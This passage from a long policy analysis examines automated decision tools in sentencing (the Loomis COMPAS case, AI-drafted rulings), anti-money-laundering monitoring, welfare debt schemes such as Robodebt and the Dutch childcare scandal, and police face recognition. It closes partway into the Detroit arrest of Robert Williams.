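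## Courts, bail, sentencing and parole

Nobody may order a judge to follow a tool when deciding a case, or discipline one who refuses, as a benefits agency can with its officers. Judicial independence means that when a defendant faces the state, the prosecutor, the prison service and the government cannot instruct the person who decides the case. Software can weaken this protection without anyone giving an order. If a ministry chooses the system and a private company designs it, they largely determine what the judge sees first.

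Judicial independence also makes courts harder to supervise. A fraud team's manager can plant test cases in the queue and retrain anyone who misses them, but a court administrator who graded judges on how often they departed from a score would be pressuring them.

### A risk score with a secret formula

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and the prosecutors dropped the more serious charges but let the judge consider them at sentencing.

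The judge sentencing Loomis received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS compares a person's criminal record and interview answers with data on other offenders, and rates three kinds of risk from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in prison.

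In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that using the score violated his constitutional right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge.

Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis said he could not check the score because Northpointe kept its formula secret. The court answered that he could check what went into it. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including his twelve earlier arrests, and he had the same copy as the judge. This answer is weak because a defendant can confirm twelve arrests without learning whether they raised the score from five to six or from five to nine. Even the Wisconsin judges did not know the weights. An explanation of the kind that the CJEU required in the Austrian mobile phone case might have shown Loomis how much the arrests affected his score.

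Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court agreed that this could be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but thought that a score weighed alongside other evidence gave the sentencing judge more information about him. Finally, he objected that COMPAS took gender into account. The court replied that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women, and that Loomis had not proved that the sentencing judge relied on his gender. He had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether the practice was discriminatory.

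The sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, which helped the state. A judge can sincerely believe that and be wrong, because it is hard to know how one would have read a file without seeing the score. A randomised trial like the one in Dane County can't determine whether the score changed a particular defendant's sentence.

The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the determinative factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to reconcile with the court's approval of using scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison. If a low score can keep one person out of prison, a similar person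 with a high score goes to prison partly because of the score.

Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Like the word "solely" in European law, this distinction depends on what the decision-maker was thinking. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would at least give an appeal court something to examine. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe, because neither side's lawyers could explain much about how COMPAS worked and she thought the court needed help.

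### Whether a warning changes anything

The court also required every background report containing a COMPAS score to carry a written warning that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person
- some studies have questioned whether the tool classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk
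- nobody has yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population
- the tool was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court misapplied precedent and offered defendants only warning labels. Every defendant's report carries the same labels, so a judge who reads them may trust COMPAS less in general but learns nothing about whether that defendant's score is wrong.

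*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested such warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases in which the researchers knew who had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions, and participants did not get better at identifying defendants who reoffended within two years. Neither plainer language nor telling participants that the machine's accuracy was low made a real difference.

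People followed the advice less when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and rewards for correct answers. However, they became less likely to follow it in the cases where it was closer to the truth. A warning can therefore make people more sceptical without helping them judge which advice to doubt.

The participants were lay people deciding on bail, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about judges passing sentence. A judge who sees the same warning in every file might take it more seriously than a juror would, or stop reading it. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) concludes from the available research that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice. This is reassuring because it suggests that judges don't automatically defer to them, but judges might treat them as advice even without a warning.

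### Rules that reserve judging to people

The EU's AI Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Its preamble excludes purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect individual cases, such as removing names from published judgments. A scheduling program is therefore outside the category, but a program that summarises witness statements is probably inside it, because condensing evidence involves interpreting it. The Act's exemption for preparatory work would not cover a system that also profiles the defendant.

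A judge can also paste a file into a general-purpose chatbot. Under the Act, whoever gives a general system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. From December 2027, a court that adopts a chatbot for this work may therefore have those duties as well as the duty to use it carefully.

Karayigit and Çelikkaya, in *The Use of AI in Criminal Justice*, describe the EU's approach as one in which AI complements rather than replaces human judgment in the justice system. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 applies a similar idea by reserving to the judge every decision about interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. This covers the steps towards a judgment as well as the result, so an Italian judge who chose the sentence personally but let a model decide which witness was credible would apparently break the law.

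Until the AI Act fully applies, Italy's justice ministry authorises the use of AI in the ordinary courts. This gives the courts a check on unreliable software, but it also gives a government minister some control over the tools judges use.

Under Article 47 of France's data protection law, a court decision that assesses someone's conduct cannot be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For other kinds of decision, the article restricts automated processing only when it is the sole basis. A French court could therefore have trouble using a risk score like the one in Loomis, even alongside other evidence. The article would probably not stop a court from using a model to summarise a case file, so long as the summary did not evaluate the defendant's personality.

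In a 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court said AI may not replace judges, however advanced it becomes. Judges may use its output only for reference, remain responsible for the judgment, and can stop using the tool at any time. The opinion also promotes software that alerts courts when a ruling deviates from similar cases. Such alerts could expose corruption or arbitrary sentences, but judges may hesitate to use their freedom to ignore the tool if a superior will hear about it.

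The High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. It bars judges from using AI to reach findings or decide orders and judgments, limits them to approved tools, and requires courts to record each use and how a person checked the output. Kerala's policy deals more directly than the other rules with judges who ask a chatbot for help. It is hard to enforce, because a judge who leaves a use out of the record is unlikely to be caught.

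### Advice for courts and release decisions

*Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025), from a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, requires systems to be safe and reliable, confidential and secure, effective and helpful, fair and just, and democratic and accountable. More usefully, it distinguishes simple checklists, which outsiders can easily audit, from complex systems that learn from data or produce new text. The task force wants proportionately more oversight of the complex ones. On that basis, a model that summarises a defendant's file needs closer supervision than a points table like New Jersey's bail score.

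*Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, a March 2026 decision framework from the Council on Criminal Justice, turns the principles into five phases. An agency defines its problem, classifies the system, negotiates the contract, deploys the system and then monitors it. To classify the system, the agency first screens out prohibited uses, then weighs the system's risk against its likely benefit. It may then have to add safeguards, investigate further or reject the system.

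The framework defines meaningful human oversight as review with access to information, enough time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. Judges have the authority to override, but they may not have enough time, since bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic study usually lasted under five minutes.

The task force admits that staff often adopt general chatbots informally, without a purchase that would trigger a review, and it recommends a separate policy for these tools. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) found that judges in England and Wales also use AI informally, outside any pilot or design process, and that AI is spreading through the justice system faster than independent evidence about its effects is becoming available.

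*AI in our Justice System* (Adams Bhatti, 2025), from the British legal organisation JUSTICE, proposes a shorter test. Any use of AI should aim to improve access to justice, fair and lawful decisions, or openness to scrutiny. Everyone involved, including the developer, would also have a duty to identify risks to human rights and the rule of law, and to pause, redesign or stop the project if those risks are significant. Efficiency alone would not meet this test, so a ministry would have to explain how saving a judge's time would help the people in court. The duty to stop is the most demanding part, but it needs someone other than the project's managers to decide when a risk is significant.

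In Scotland, proposals to use AI have come with plans to send fewer people to prison. Industry Slice's *A sharp slice of what matters in Scottish law* (2026) reports that Martyn Evans, who chaired a sentencing commission set up by the Scottish government, advocates using AI to assess the risk of releasing offenders and to help judges choose between jail and community service. Digital Watch's *AI redefines criminal justice decision making* describes what is probably the same proposal and attributes it to government advisers. AI would structure data, draft reports and support risk assessments, while people would make the final decisions on sentences and release.

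The Scottish Sentencing and Penal Policy Commission's own report, *Justice That Works*, is more cautious. AI was not a central focus of the commission's work, but the report recommends a government unit to coordinate digital projects and ensure that the justice system uses technology ethically. It also found that Scottish justice data are fragmented and often on paper, and that courts frequently make life-changing decisions without complete, up-to-date information. Software that structures these records could make them easier to read, but it could also make an incomplete file look complete.

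Bad records matter particularly for parole. A parole board mainly judges whether someone would be dangerous if released, so a prediction suits its task better than it suits sentencing, which also has to reflect blame. But the prisoner depends on records that other people wrote. According to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, the UK ministry completed 9,420 assessments of reoffending risk in one week in January 2025, and prisoners complained that they could not challenge false entries. The Wisconsin court accepted the secrecy of COMPAS partly because Loomis could check the answers that went into it, but that reason does not hold if a prisoner finds a mistake and nobody will correct it.

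### A draft for the judge to sign

A risk score is visible as a separate piece of advice. A language model's influence is harder to see when it summarises the file and drafts the reasons for a sentence, which the judge then lightly edits and signs. The draft can influence the outcome without recommending anything. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) lists summarising records and drafting documents among the uses already entering the system.

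Plus, an online mathematics magazine, describes an English case in which a man seriously injured someone with a hammer. The Crown Court imposed a three-year community order with mental health treatment, which the Court of Appeal replaced with five years in prison. English law sets out five purposes of sentencing, and each judge has to decide how much weight to give each one. Two accurate summaries of a case like this could lead a judge towards different sentences if one opened with the victim's injuries and the other with the psychiatric report.

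| What the draft can determine | Invented example | Duty at risk |
|---|---|---|
| What to leave out | The summary omits a psychiatrist's remark that the defendant had just lost access to medication | To consider the relevant evidence |
| Which disputed facts to accept | "The defendant took part in the shooting", when he denies it | To hear both sides and decide who is right |
| Which purpose comes first | The reasons treat punishment as the aim and mention treatment in one line | To exercise the sentencing discretion personally |
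| Which precedent to follow | The draft cites an appeal that ended in prison and omits one that upheld a community order | To apply the law correctly |

Omissions from an AI-written draft or summary can be harder to catch than the hallucinations critics often worry about, in which a model invents a fact or a case. Hallucinations are dangerous, but a judge or opposing lawyer can look up a citation and find that it doesn't exist. When a draft leaves out a precedent, they have no citation to check. The defendant is usually best placed to notice an omission but may never see the summary.

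Lack of disclosure might itself be a legal problem. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), which Loomis relied on, the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that a judge had based partly on a report the defence had not seen in full. The Wisconsin Supreme Court distinguished that case because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of his scores. That distinction would not apply if a judge privately used an AI summary. A court might reply that the summary only shortens documents the defence already has and adds no new evidence, but that argument is weaker if the judge never read the documents.

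AI drafting could also weaken the duty to give reasons. Wisconsin appeal courts can overturn a sentence that lacks an "explained judicial reasoning process", but a fluent AI draft would appear to satisfy that rule even if the judge had not reasoned. The Scottish Sentencing and Penal Policy Commission considers the duty to give reasons "far more than procedural". It found that court clerks write the record of a sentence in Scotland, and that some judges say only that no alternative to prison is appropriate. It wants judges themselves to explain in writing which community sentences they considered before imposing a short prison term, and why none was suitable. The commission was not writing about AI, but a model that can produce a plausible explanation for any sentence would defeat the purpose of requiring those explanations.

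Judges have long signed drafts written by their clerks, so a judgment can be the judge's own even if someone else drafted it. A model's draft is more of a concern because a clerk works for one judge, can hear the case, and can say what they found difficult. The same model may draft for hundreds of judges, which spreads any tendency in its summaries across all of their courts and reduces the benefit of having many independent judges.

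Cox (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that human judges cannot give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines, so on this view the demand for explanation does not favour judges. But Cox also argues that building a machine usually means fixing its objectives in advance, including objectives that the law leaves uncertain. The hammer case shows why that matters, since the two courts could disagree openly about the purpose of the sentence.

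The number of edits a judge makes to a model's draft is poor evidence of who decided the case, because a judge may change little either when the draft accurately records their reasons or when they have not read it. Who decided depends on the order of the work. If the judge reads the file, reaches a decision and dictates the main grounds before the model writes anything, the model has only supplied wording. If the judge reads only the summary and approves the model's proposed sentence, the judge has probably breached the Italian and Kerala rules and, in any country, has left the assessment of the evidence to software.

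### The cost of waiting

A slow court also harms people, including defendants who wait in jail for their trial. A prisoner who is fit for release loses a week of liberty for each week a parole hearing is delayed. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Ehrlich, 2026) argues that AI can now read the papers in a case and competently draft a ruling, and that overburdened courts will probably find it irresistible.

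A model that helps judges prepare and write up cases could greatly shorten court backlogs. Suppose a judge works 40 hours a week, and each case takes two hours to hear and three to prepare and write up. The judge finishes eight cases a week, so a backlog of 400 takes 50 weeks. If a model cuts the three hours to one, the judge finishes about 13 cases a week and clears the backlog in 30 weeks. The last person in the queue waits 20 weeks less, and may be spared those weeks in a cell.

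Anyone who wants to forbid AI drafts of rulings has to explain why someone should wait longer for a ruling. The risk of mistakes in a draft is not enough reason, because tired judges make mistakes too, and even a correct ruling can be useless if it comes late. Under JUSTICE's test, a shorter wait could count as better access to justice.

The calculation is weak because the model saves time on reading the evidence and testing the reasons. Judges might have spent some of the two hours saved on each case on formatting and standard paragraphs, but they would have spent some of it finding problems, such as a psychiatric report that contradicts the police account. The calculation also assumes that defendants won't appeal more often and that appeal courts won't send more cases back. Either would make the queue grow again.

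Courts can get some of the benefits of AI at much less risk by using it first for transcripts, scheduling and finding documents in a file. AI drafts of decisions are also easier to justify for an uncontested small debt claim than for a sentence, which may send the defendant to prison. In sentencing, the court could send an AI summary of the case file to both sides before the hearing and ask them to correct it. If the defence points out that the summary missed a page, the judge has to go back to the file, and the court loses some of the time it had saved.

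## Money laundering, fraud and the recovery of public money

EU and American law generally forbid a bank to reveal that it has reported a customer to the authorities for payments that look suspicious, so the customer cannot correct a mistake in the report. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could read the risk scores that the judge saw, even though the company that produced them kept its formula secret.

### How a bank monitors payments

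Banks must look for signs that customers are moving the proceeds of crime or financing terrorism. Small banks often rely on staff who notice odd behaviour or read daily lists of transactions. Larger banks use *transaction monitoring* software, which checks payments and raises an alert when one matches a rule or gets a high score from a model.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people split their deposits to stay under that limit. A rule might therefore flag a customer who deposits $9,500 in cash three times in a month. A model instead learns which combinations of features appeared in past cases that were reported as suspicious, and can detect chains of payments that no single rule describes. But banks seldom find out whether a customer was laundering money, so a model trained on a bank's old reports learns mostly what the bank's analysts found suspicious.

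An analyst then triages each alert and must decide quickly whether the payment has an innocent explanation, needs a deeper investigation or should be reported (*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, 2026). The bank sends its reports to a *financial intelligence unit*, a national body that analyses them and passes leads to investigators. American institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

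Most bank alerts never become suspicious activity reports. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 American banks, counted about 16 million alerts and just over 640,000 reports in 2017, or one report for every 25 alerts. At banks that kept records, a median of 4 percent of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) cites an estimate that 95 percent of automatic alerts are false.

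The institute represents banks, which would like lighter reporting duties. Its 4 percent figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can read one without contacting the bank. The GAO, the US government's audit office, noted that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60 percent of suspicious activity reports by December 2019, and estimated that 72 percent of investigators at six federal agencies had used reports from banks in their work. A closed alert also doesn't prove that the customer was innocent, since the analyst may have missed something.

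Even so, an analyst who closes about 24 of every 25 alerts will find it hard to stay attentive, as the base rates for mass screening suggest. The law also makes it safer to report a doubtful case than to close it. EU law protects a bank from liability when it reports a customer in good faith, but a bank that overlooks a launderer may face a penalty.

*AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a paper from the Dutch banking association NVB, states that bank analysts decide whether to file each report, with "meaningful human intervention". On that account, the software is decision support, however many alerts it raises.

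### A report the customer may not know about

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation requires a bank to report a payment of any amount if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a link to crime. The bank must normally hold the payment until it has filed the report. It can then release the money if the financial intelligence unit gives no contrary instruction within three working days. Under Article 73, the bank must not tell the customer about the report or that it has assessed the payment.

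Reports of suspected money laundering are kept secret for good reason, since a launderer who learned of one could move the money and destroy the records. But notice and appeal, the usual safeguards against a wrong flag, only work if people know what they are suspected of.

A café owner at a beach resort might deposit €4,000 in cash every Monday in July and August and almost nothing in winter. The software flags the deposits, and an analyst who does not know the area's trade is seasonal reports them. If the bank holds the owner's next transfer, a supplier goes unpaid. A few weeks of till receipts could explain the deposits, but the bank cannot tell the owner what raised suspicion. Staff can ask ordinary questions about where the cash came from, as long as they do not reveal the assessment, but the owner may not realise how much depends on the answers.

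Someone else who can see the file therefore has to do the checking. The regulation requires banks to record every assessment, including those that end without a report, and to keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends. A supervisor could check a random sample of these records for reports with no real grounds and for groups of customers whom analysts report on weaker evidence than others.

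A false suspicion can also spread from one bank to another. Under Article 75, banks in an information-sharing partnership may exchange the output of AI systems only if the process had "adequate human oversight", and each bank must assess what it receives before acting on it. Without that assessment, one analyst's mistake could lead several banks to close the café owner's accounts.

### What Article 76(5) requires

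The same regulation lets banks make decisions using automated processes, including AI, on these conditions:

- The system may use only data that the bank obtained through *customer due diligence*, its checks on who its customers are and what they do.
- There must be "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.
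- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion.

These rules apply from 10 July 2027, or from 10 July 2029 for football clubs and agents, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2024).

Article 76(5) improves on the GDPR in one respect. It requires human intervention in the decisions it lists, so the customer does not first have to show that a decision was solely automated. The intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, which a bank would struggle to show if one employee had approved 200 account closures in an afternoon.

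However, the list does not cover holding a payment from an existing customer's account, although it does cover refusing a one-off transaction for someone who is not a regular customer. If software alone held the café owner's transfer, the owner would have to rely on the GDPR.

The exception for suspicion reports may matter more. Suppose the bank closes the café owner's account a month after filing its report. It owes the owner an explanation but cannot mention the report, so it may offer only a vague statement about its risk appetite. The exception could protect only the report itself, or it could cover every decision that rests on the same suspicion. If it protects only the report, the bank would still have to justify the closure with evidence about the deposits. For trade secrets, the CJEU lets a regulator or court decide how much to reveal, and that approach would suit suspicion reports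 too.

### Outside the AI Act's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act adds little protection here. It lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". No other entry on the list clearly covers a bank's transaction monitoring.

According to the Act's preamble, the high-risk category for law enforcement also excludes AI for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities, and systems that financial intelligence units use for administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law. The preamble justifies the category by the power of law enforcement bodies to watch, arrest and detain people, which tax assessors usually lack.

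Banks have good arguments for the exception. Card fraud takes seconds, financial supervisors already inspect banks' controls, and an alert that an analyst closes generally harms nobody. Article 76(5) will also protect customers in the decisions that affect them most.

But someone who loses their only bank account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, and the loss is just as serious whether the software was detecting fraud or scoring credit. The exception also removes the AI Act's oversight duties from a field where secrecy already makes it harder for people to learn of decisions and appeal them. It is much easier to defend for software that only sends payments to an analyst than for a score that leads banks to drop customers.

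Whether the Act's list covers a model depends on the model's task rather than the institution using it. The list probably doesn't cover a tax office's model for choosing which returns to audit. If the office also pays benefits, as the Dutch one does, the list does cover a model that helps it decide whether to revoke or reclaim them, because public benefits have their own entry.

### Robodebt

Benefits agencies, unlike banks, can usually tell people what they suspect them of. Australia's agency did so in hundreds of thousands of letters, many of which were wrong because they relied on a simple but flawed calculation.

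Centrelink, which pays Australian benefits, calculates most of them by the fortnight, so it needs to know what a claimant earned in each fortnight. The tax office generally had only a total from each employer, often for a whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme known as Robodebt spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported.

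A hypothetical benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A cleaner is out of work for half the year, correctly reports no income and receives A$550 in each of 13 fortnights. The cleaner then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights. The year's earnings are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| During the 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
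|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment in total | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The cleaner owes nothing but gets a demand for A$5,850. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, which people who move in and out of work seldom have. It can also hide a real debt. If a person on benefit all year earned A$2,600 in a single fortnight and did not report it, their earnings would average A$100 a fortnight, and the system would find no overpayment.

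Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch between a person's reported income and tax records as a reason to investigate. They could ask employers for payslips, and they handled about 20,000 cases a year. The new system wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, it used an average calculated from the tax records. Shifting the work of proof onto the people alleged to owe money allowed officials to start about 20,000 cases a week at the scheme's peak, some fifty times the old rate.

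The Australian government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a class action settlement in 2021. The judge called the scheme a "shameful chapter", as *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) recounts.

Appeals did little to stop Robodebt. According to Bednarz and Zalnieriute's book, outside tribunals corrected 0.05 percent of Robodebts. Claimants found Centrelink's calculations hard to follow, and when tribunal members found averaging unlawful, the government did not appeal, which avoided the risk of a public ruling. The book contrasts this with a Swedish student support scheme in which case officers explained a discrepancy and let the student correct wrong information immediately.

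In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income was not enough to establish one woman's debt. Neither a program nor an official could lawfully raise a debt on that evidence alone, so it hardly mattered whether an official had reached a conclusion, which was the question in Pintarich.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year left out their advice. The commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

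These findings make it doubtful that an official at the end of the process would have been a sufficient safeguard. An official who saw only the average could not have spotted the mistake in the cleaner's case. The official would have needed the payslips, the authority to drop the debt, and superiors willing to hear that the method was unlawful.

The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a body to audit them and rules that independent experts could examine. The government accepted this at least in principle and began consulting on a framework in November 2024. A new Administrative Review Tribunal had opened in October. The law that created it also revived a council to look for problems across the administrative review system.

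From 10 December 2026, changes to the Privacy Act will require agencies and companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal data their programs use in decisions that significantly affect people. Such disclosure is useful but might not have exposed Robodebt, because Centrelink could truthfully have stated that it compared reported income with tax records without mentioning that it divided a year's pay by 26.

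### Officials in the loop in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families lost their homes and savings even though officials were involved throughout. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score benefit applications for the risk of mistakes and fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model had treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that reviewers received no explanation for the high scores.

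Much of the harm came from decisions officials made afterwards. If a parent could not document part of the childcare costs or had paid slightly too little towards them, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and paid €900 of a required €1,000 might have to repay all €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. One anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used.

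The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called its report "Unprecedented Injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

The two scandals suggest that automation was not solely to blame. Removing staff let the Australian scheme produce false debts much faster, but Dutch staff enforced a ruinous rule by hand and treated a flag as grounds for distrust. Limiting repayment to the amount overpaid would have protected Dutch parents better than adding a second reviewer to apply the same policy.

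### Bank accounts and the UK's 2025 Act

Under the UK's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, DWP can send a bank an "eligibility verification notice" asking for information on accounts that meet certain indicators, according to the child poverty charity CPAG. For Universal Credit, one obvious indicator is savings above £16,000, the point at which entitlement ends. The power came into force in February 2026, and the government published the code of practice on 14 May, according to the minister's statement to Parliament (Western, 2026, *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*).

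While the bill was before Parliament, ministers promised that a person would always be involved in decisions about someone's benefits. CPAG explains that after a bank identifies a claimant, DWP uses its "business-as-usual" processes to decide whether to suspend payment or change the award. HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions in 2025 would have met the same promise, since staff suspended every payment by hand.

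The promised review by an officer will protect claimants better if the officer asks about the money before stopping a payment. A claimant with £17,000 in the bank may have just received £3,000 in backdated benefits, which the rules normally ignore for a year. That person still qualifies, but the bank sees only the balance, and an officer who sees nothing else will make the same mistake as the software.

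Mistakes can do more harm because the Act also strengthens DWP's powers to recover debts. One of its codes covers taking money directly from people's bank accounts and disqualifying debtors from driving. In the worst case, a wrong match that nobody catches could lead to a debt that DWP then collects from the same account.

The Act provides for an independent review of the bank checks. A reviewer can learn things that no single claimant can, such as how many of the people banks identify turn out to be entitled. DWP could publish that figure with the number whose payments it stopped in the meantime.

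### South Africa's social relief grant

South Africa has gone further by letting automated checks decide who is poor enough for help. Its Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 for people aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves, and now pays R370 a month, about US$23. Regulations from 2022 limited applications to an online system that verifies income through bank accounts and government databases, and appeals were also online. In many cases, the regulations treated the system's result as definitive, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

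The bank check could count any deposit as income. A loan from a sister, or cash a neighbour had sent for someone else's medicine, might therefore make an applicant look too well off. This is much like the error in Robodebt, where officials replaced the income specified in law with a figure that was easier to obtain. Unlike Robodebt, the South African checks were written into regulations, so the challengers had to contest the regulations themselves.

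The number of grant recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The rules had also changed, so the fall alone does not show how many people the system wrongly refused.

In January 2025 the North Gauteng High Court found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those authorising the bank and database checks. As Roberts (2026) reports, the court held that the system's design was unlawful because it shut out millions of otherwise eligible people. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit in line with living costs and increase the grant over time.

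The government appealed, arguing that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The cost is a serious consideration in deciding how generous the grant should be, but it does not affect whether a borrowed R500 counts as income. The appeal judges asked whether the online system excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills.

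The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About eight million people now receive the grant, and the government has put off a permanent replacement until the court rules. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends a court's order, so someone wrongly refused the grant this month because of the bank check may have to wait for the outcome of a case that began in July 2023.

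## Policing, face recognition and risk alerts

Police can't undo a mistaken street stop or a night in a cell the way a government can pay arrears on a grant it wrongly refused. Software can also do harm by not raising an alarm. If it rates a threatened woman as low-risk and officers send her home, an appeal may come too late to protect her.

### From threshold to arrest

Police use face recognition in three ways. A live system compares passers-by with a watchlist. A retrospective search compares one image, often from a security camera, with a database of photos and produces a *candidate list* ranked by similarity. With a handheld system, an officer photographs someone they have stopped to check their identity.

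A retrospective search can produce a list of candidates even if the culprit is not in the database, because the software ranks whoever is there. An analyst then chooses which candidate, if any, to pass to detectives. A live system relies more on a pre-set threshold to select candidates.

London's Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 until mid-2024 and has since raised it to 0.64. The higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. The length of the watchlist also matters, because the software compares each face with every entry. Holgate and Farbey, the judges in the Thompson case, cite laboratory tests at 0.6 in which one face in 6,000 set off a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000, compared with one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. At those rates, if 50,000 people pass the cameras, there would be about eight false alerts with the longer list and about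 one with the shorter.

The system did better on the street than in those tests, with one false alert for every 33,435 faces between January and early September 2024 and none among the 453 alerts in the rest of that year. The tests showed no statistically significant differences by race or gender at a threshold of 0.6, but Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that lower thresholds introduced racial bias. They add that the police delete each watchlist after use, so nobody can independently check whether the cameras missed anyone.

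Before acting on an alert, officers must consider whether something such as poor lighting might have caused a false match. Under the force's policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop and should not by itself be grounds for an arrest, search or detention. But the policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person.

Most alerts in Manchester, as at Oxford Circus, ended without an arrest. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records 40 alerts, none known to be false, in four city-centre deployments around the start of 2026. They led to 13 arrests, 13 other outcomes and 13 cases in which officers took no action. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws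 for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Checking on registered offenders is a legitimate police task, but most of those stopped had apparently done nothing wrong that day.

When face recognition cameras mistook Shaun Thompson for his brother, he could show officers a photo of his passport on his phone. A person with no identification to show would find it harder to end the stop.

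With handheld systems, an officer has to decide to stop someone before the software offers a match, rather than after. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, reports that 100 Metropolitan Police officers are trying them out, and objects that they permit scans without consent. The trade body techUK notes in *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework* that officers can use them to verify someone's identity without taking the person into custody. This helps an innocent person without papers, but software that confuses two brothers on a street camera might also confuse them on a phone.

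### How a lead became an arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They held him for thirty hours in an overcrowded, dirty cell, according to IBTimes UK's *Facial Recognition Fail*. A face search using an image from the shop's security camera had returned Williams as a possible match, and a detective put his photo in a lineup. The witness who picked him out had not been at the theft and had seen only the footage.

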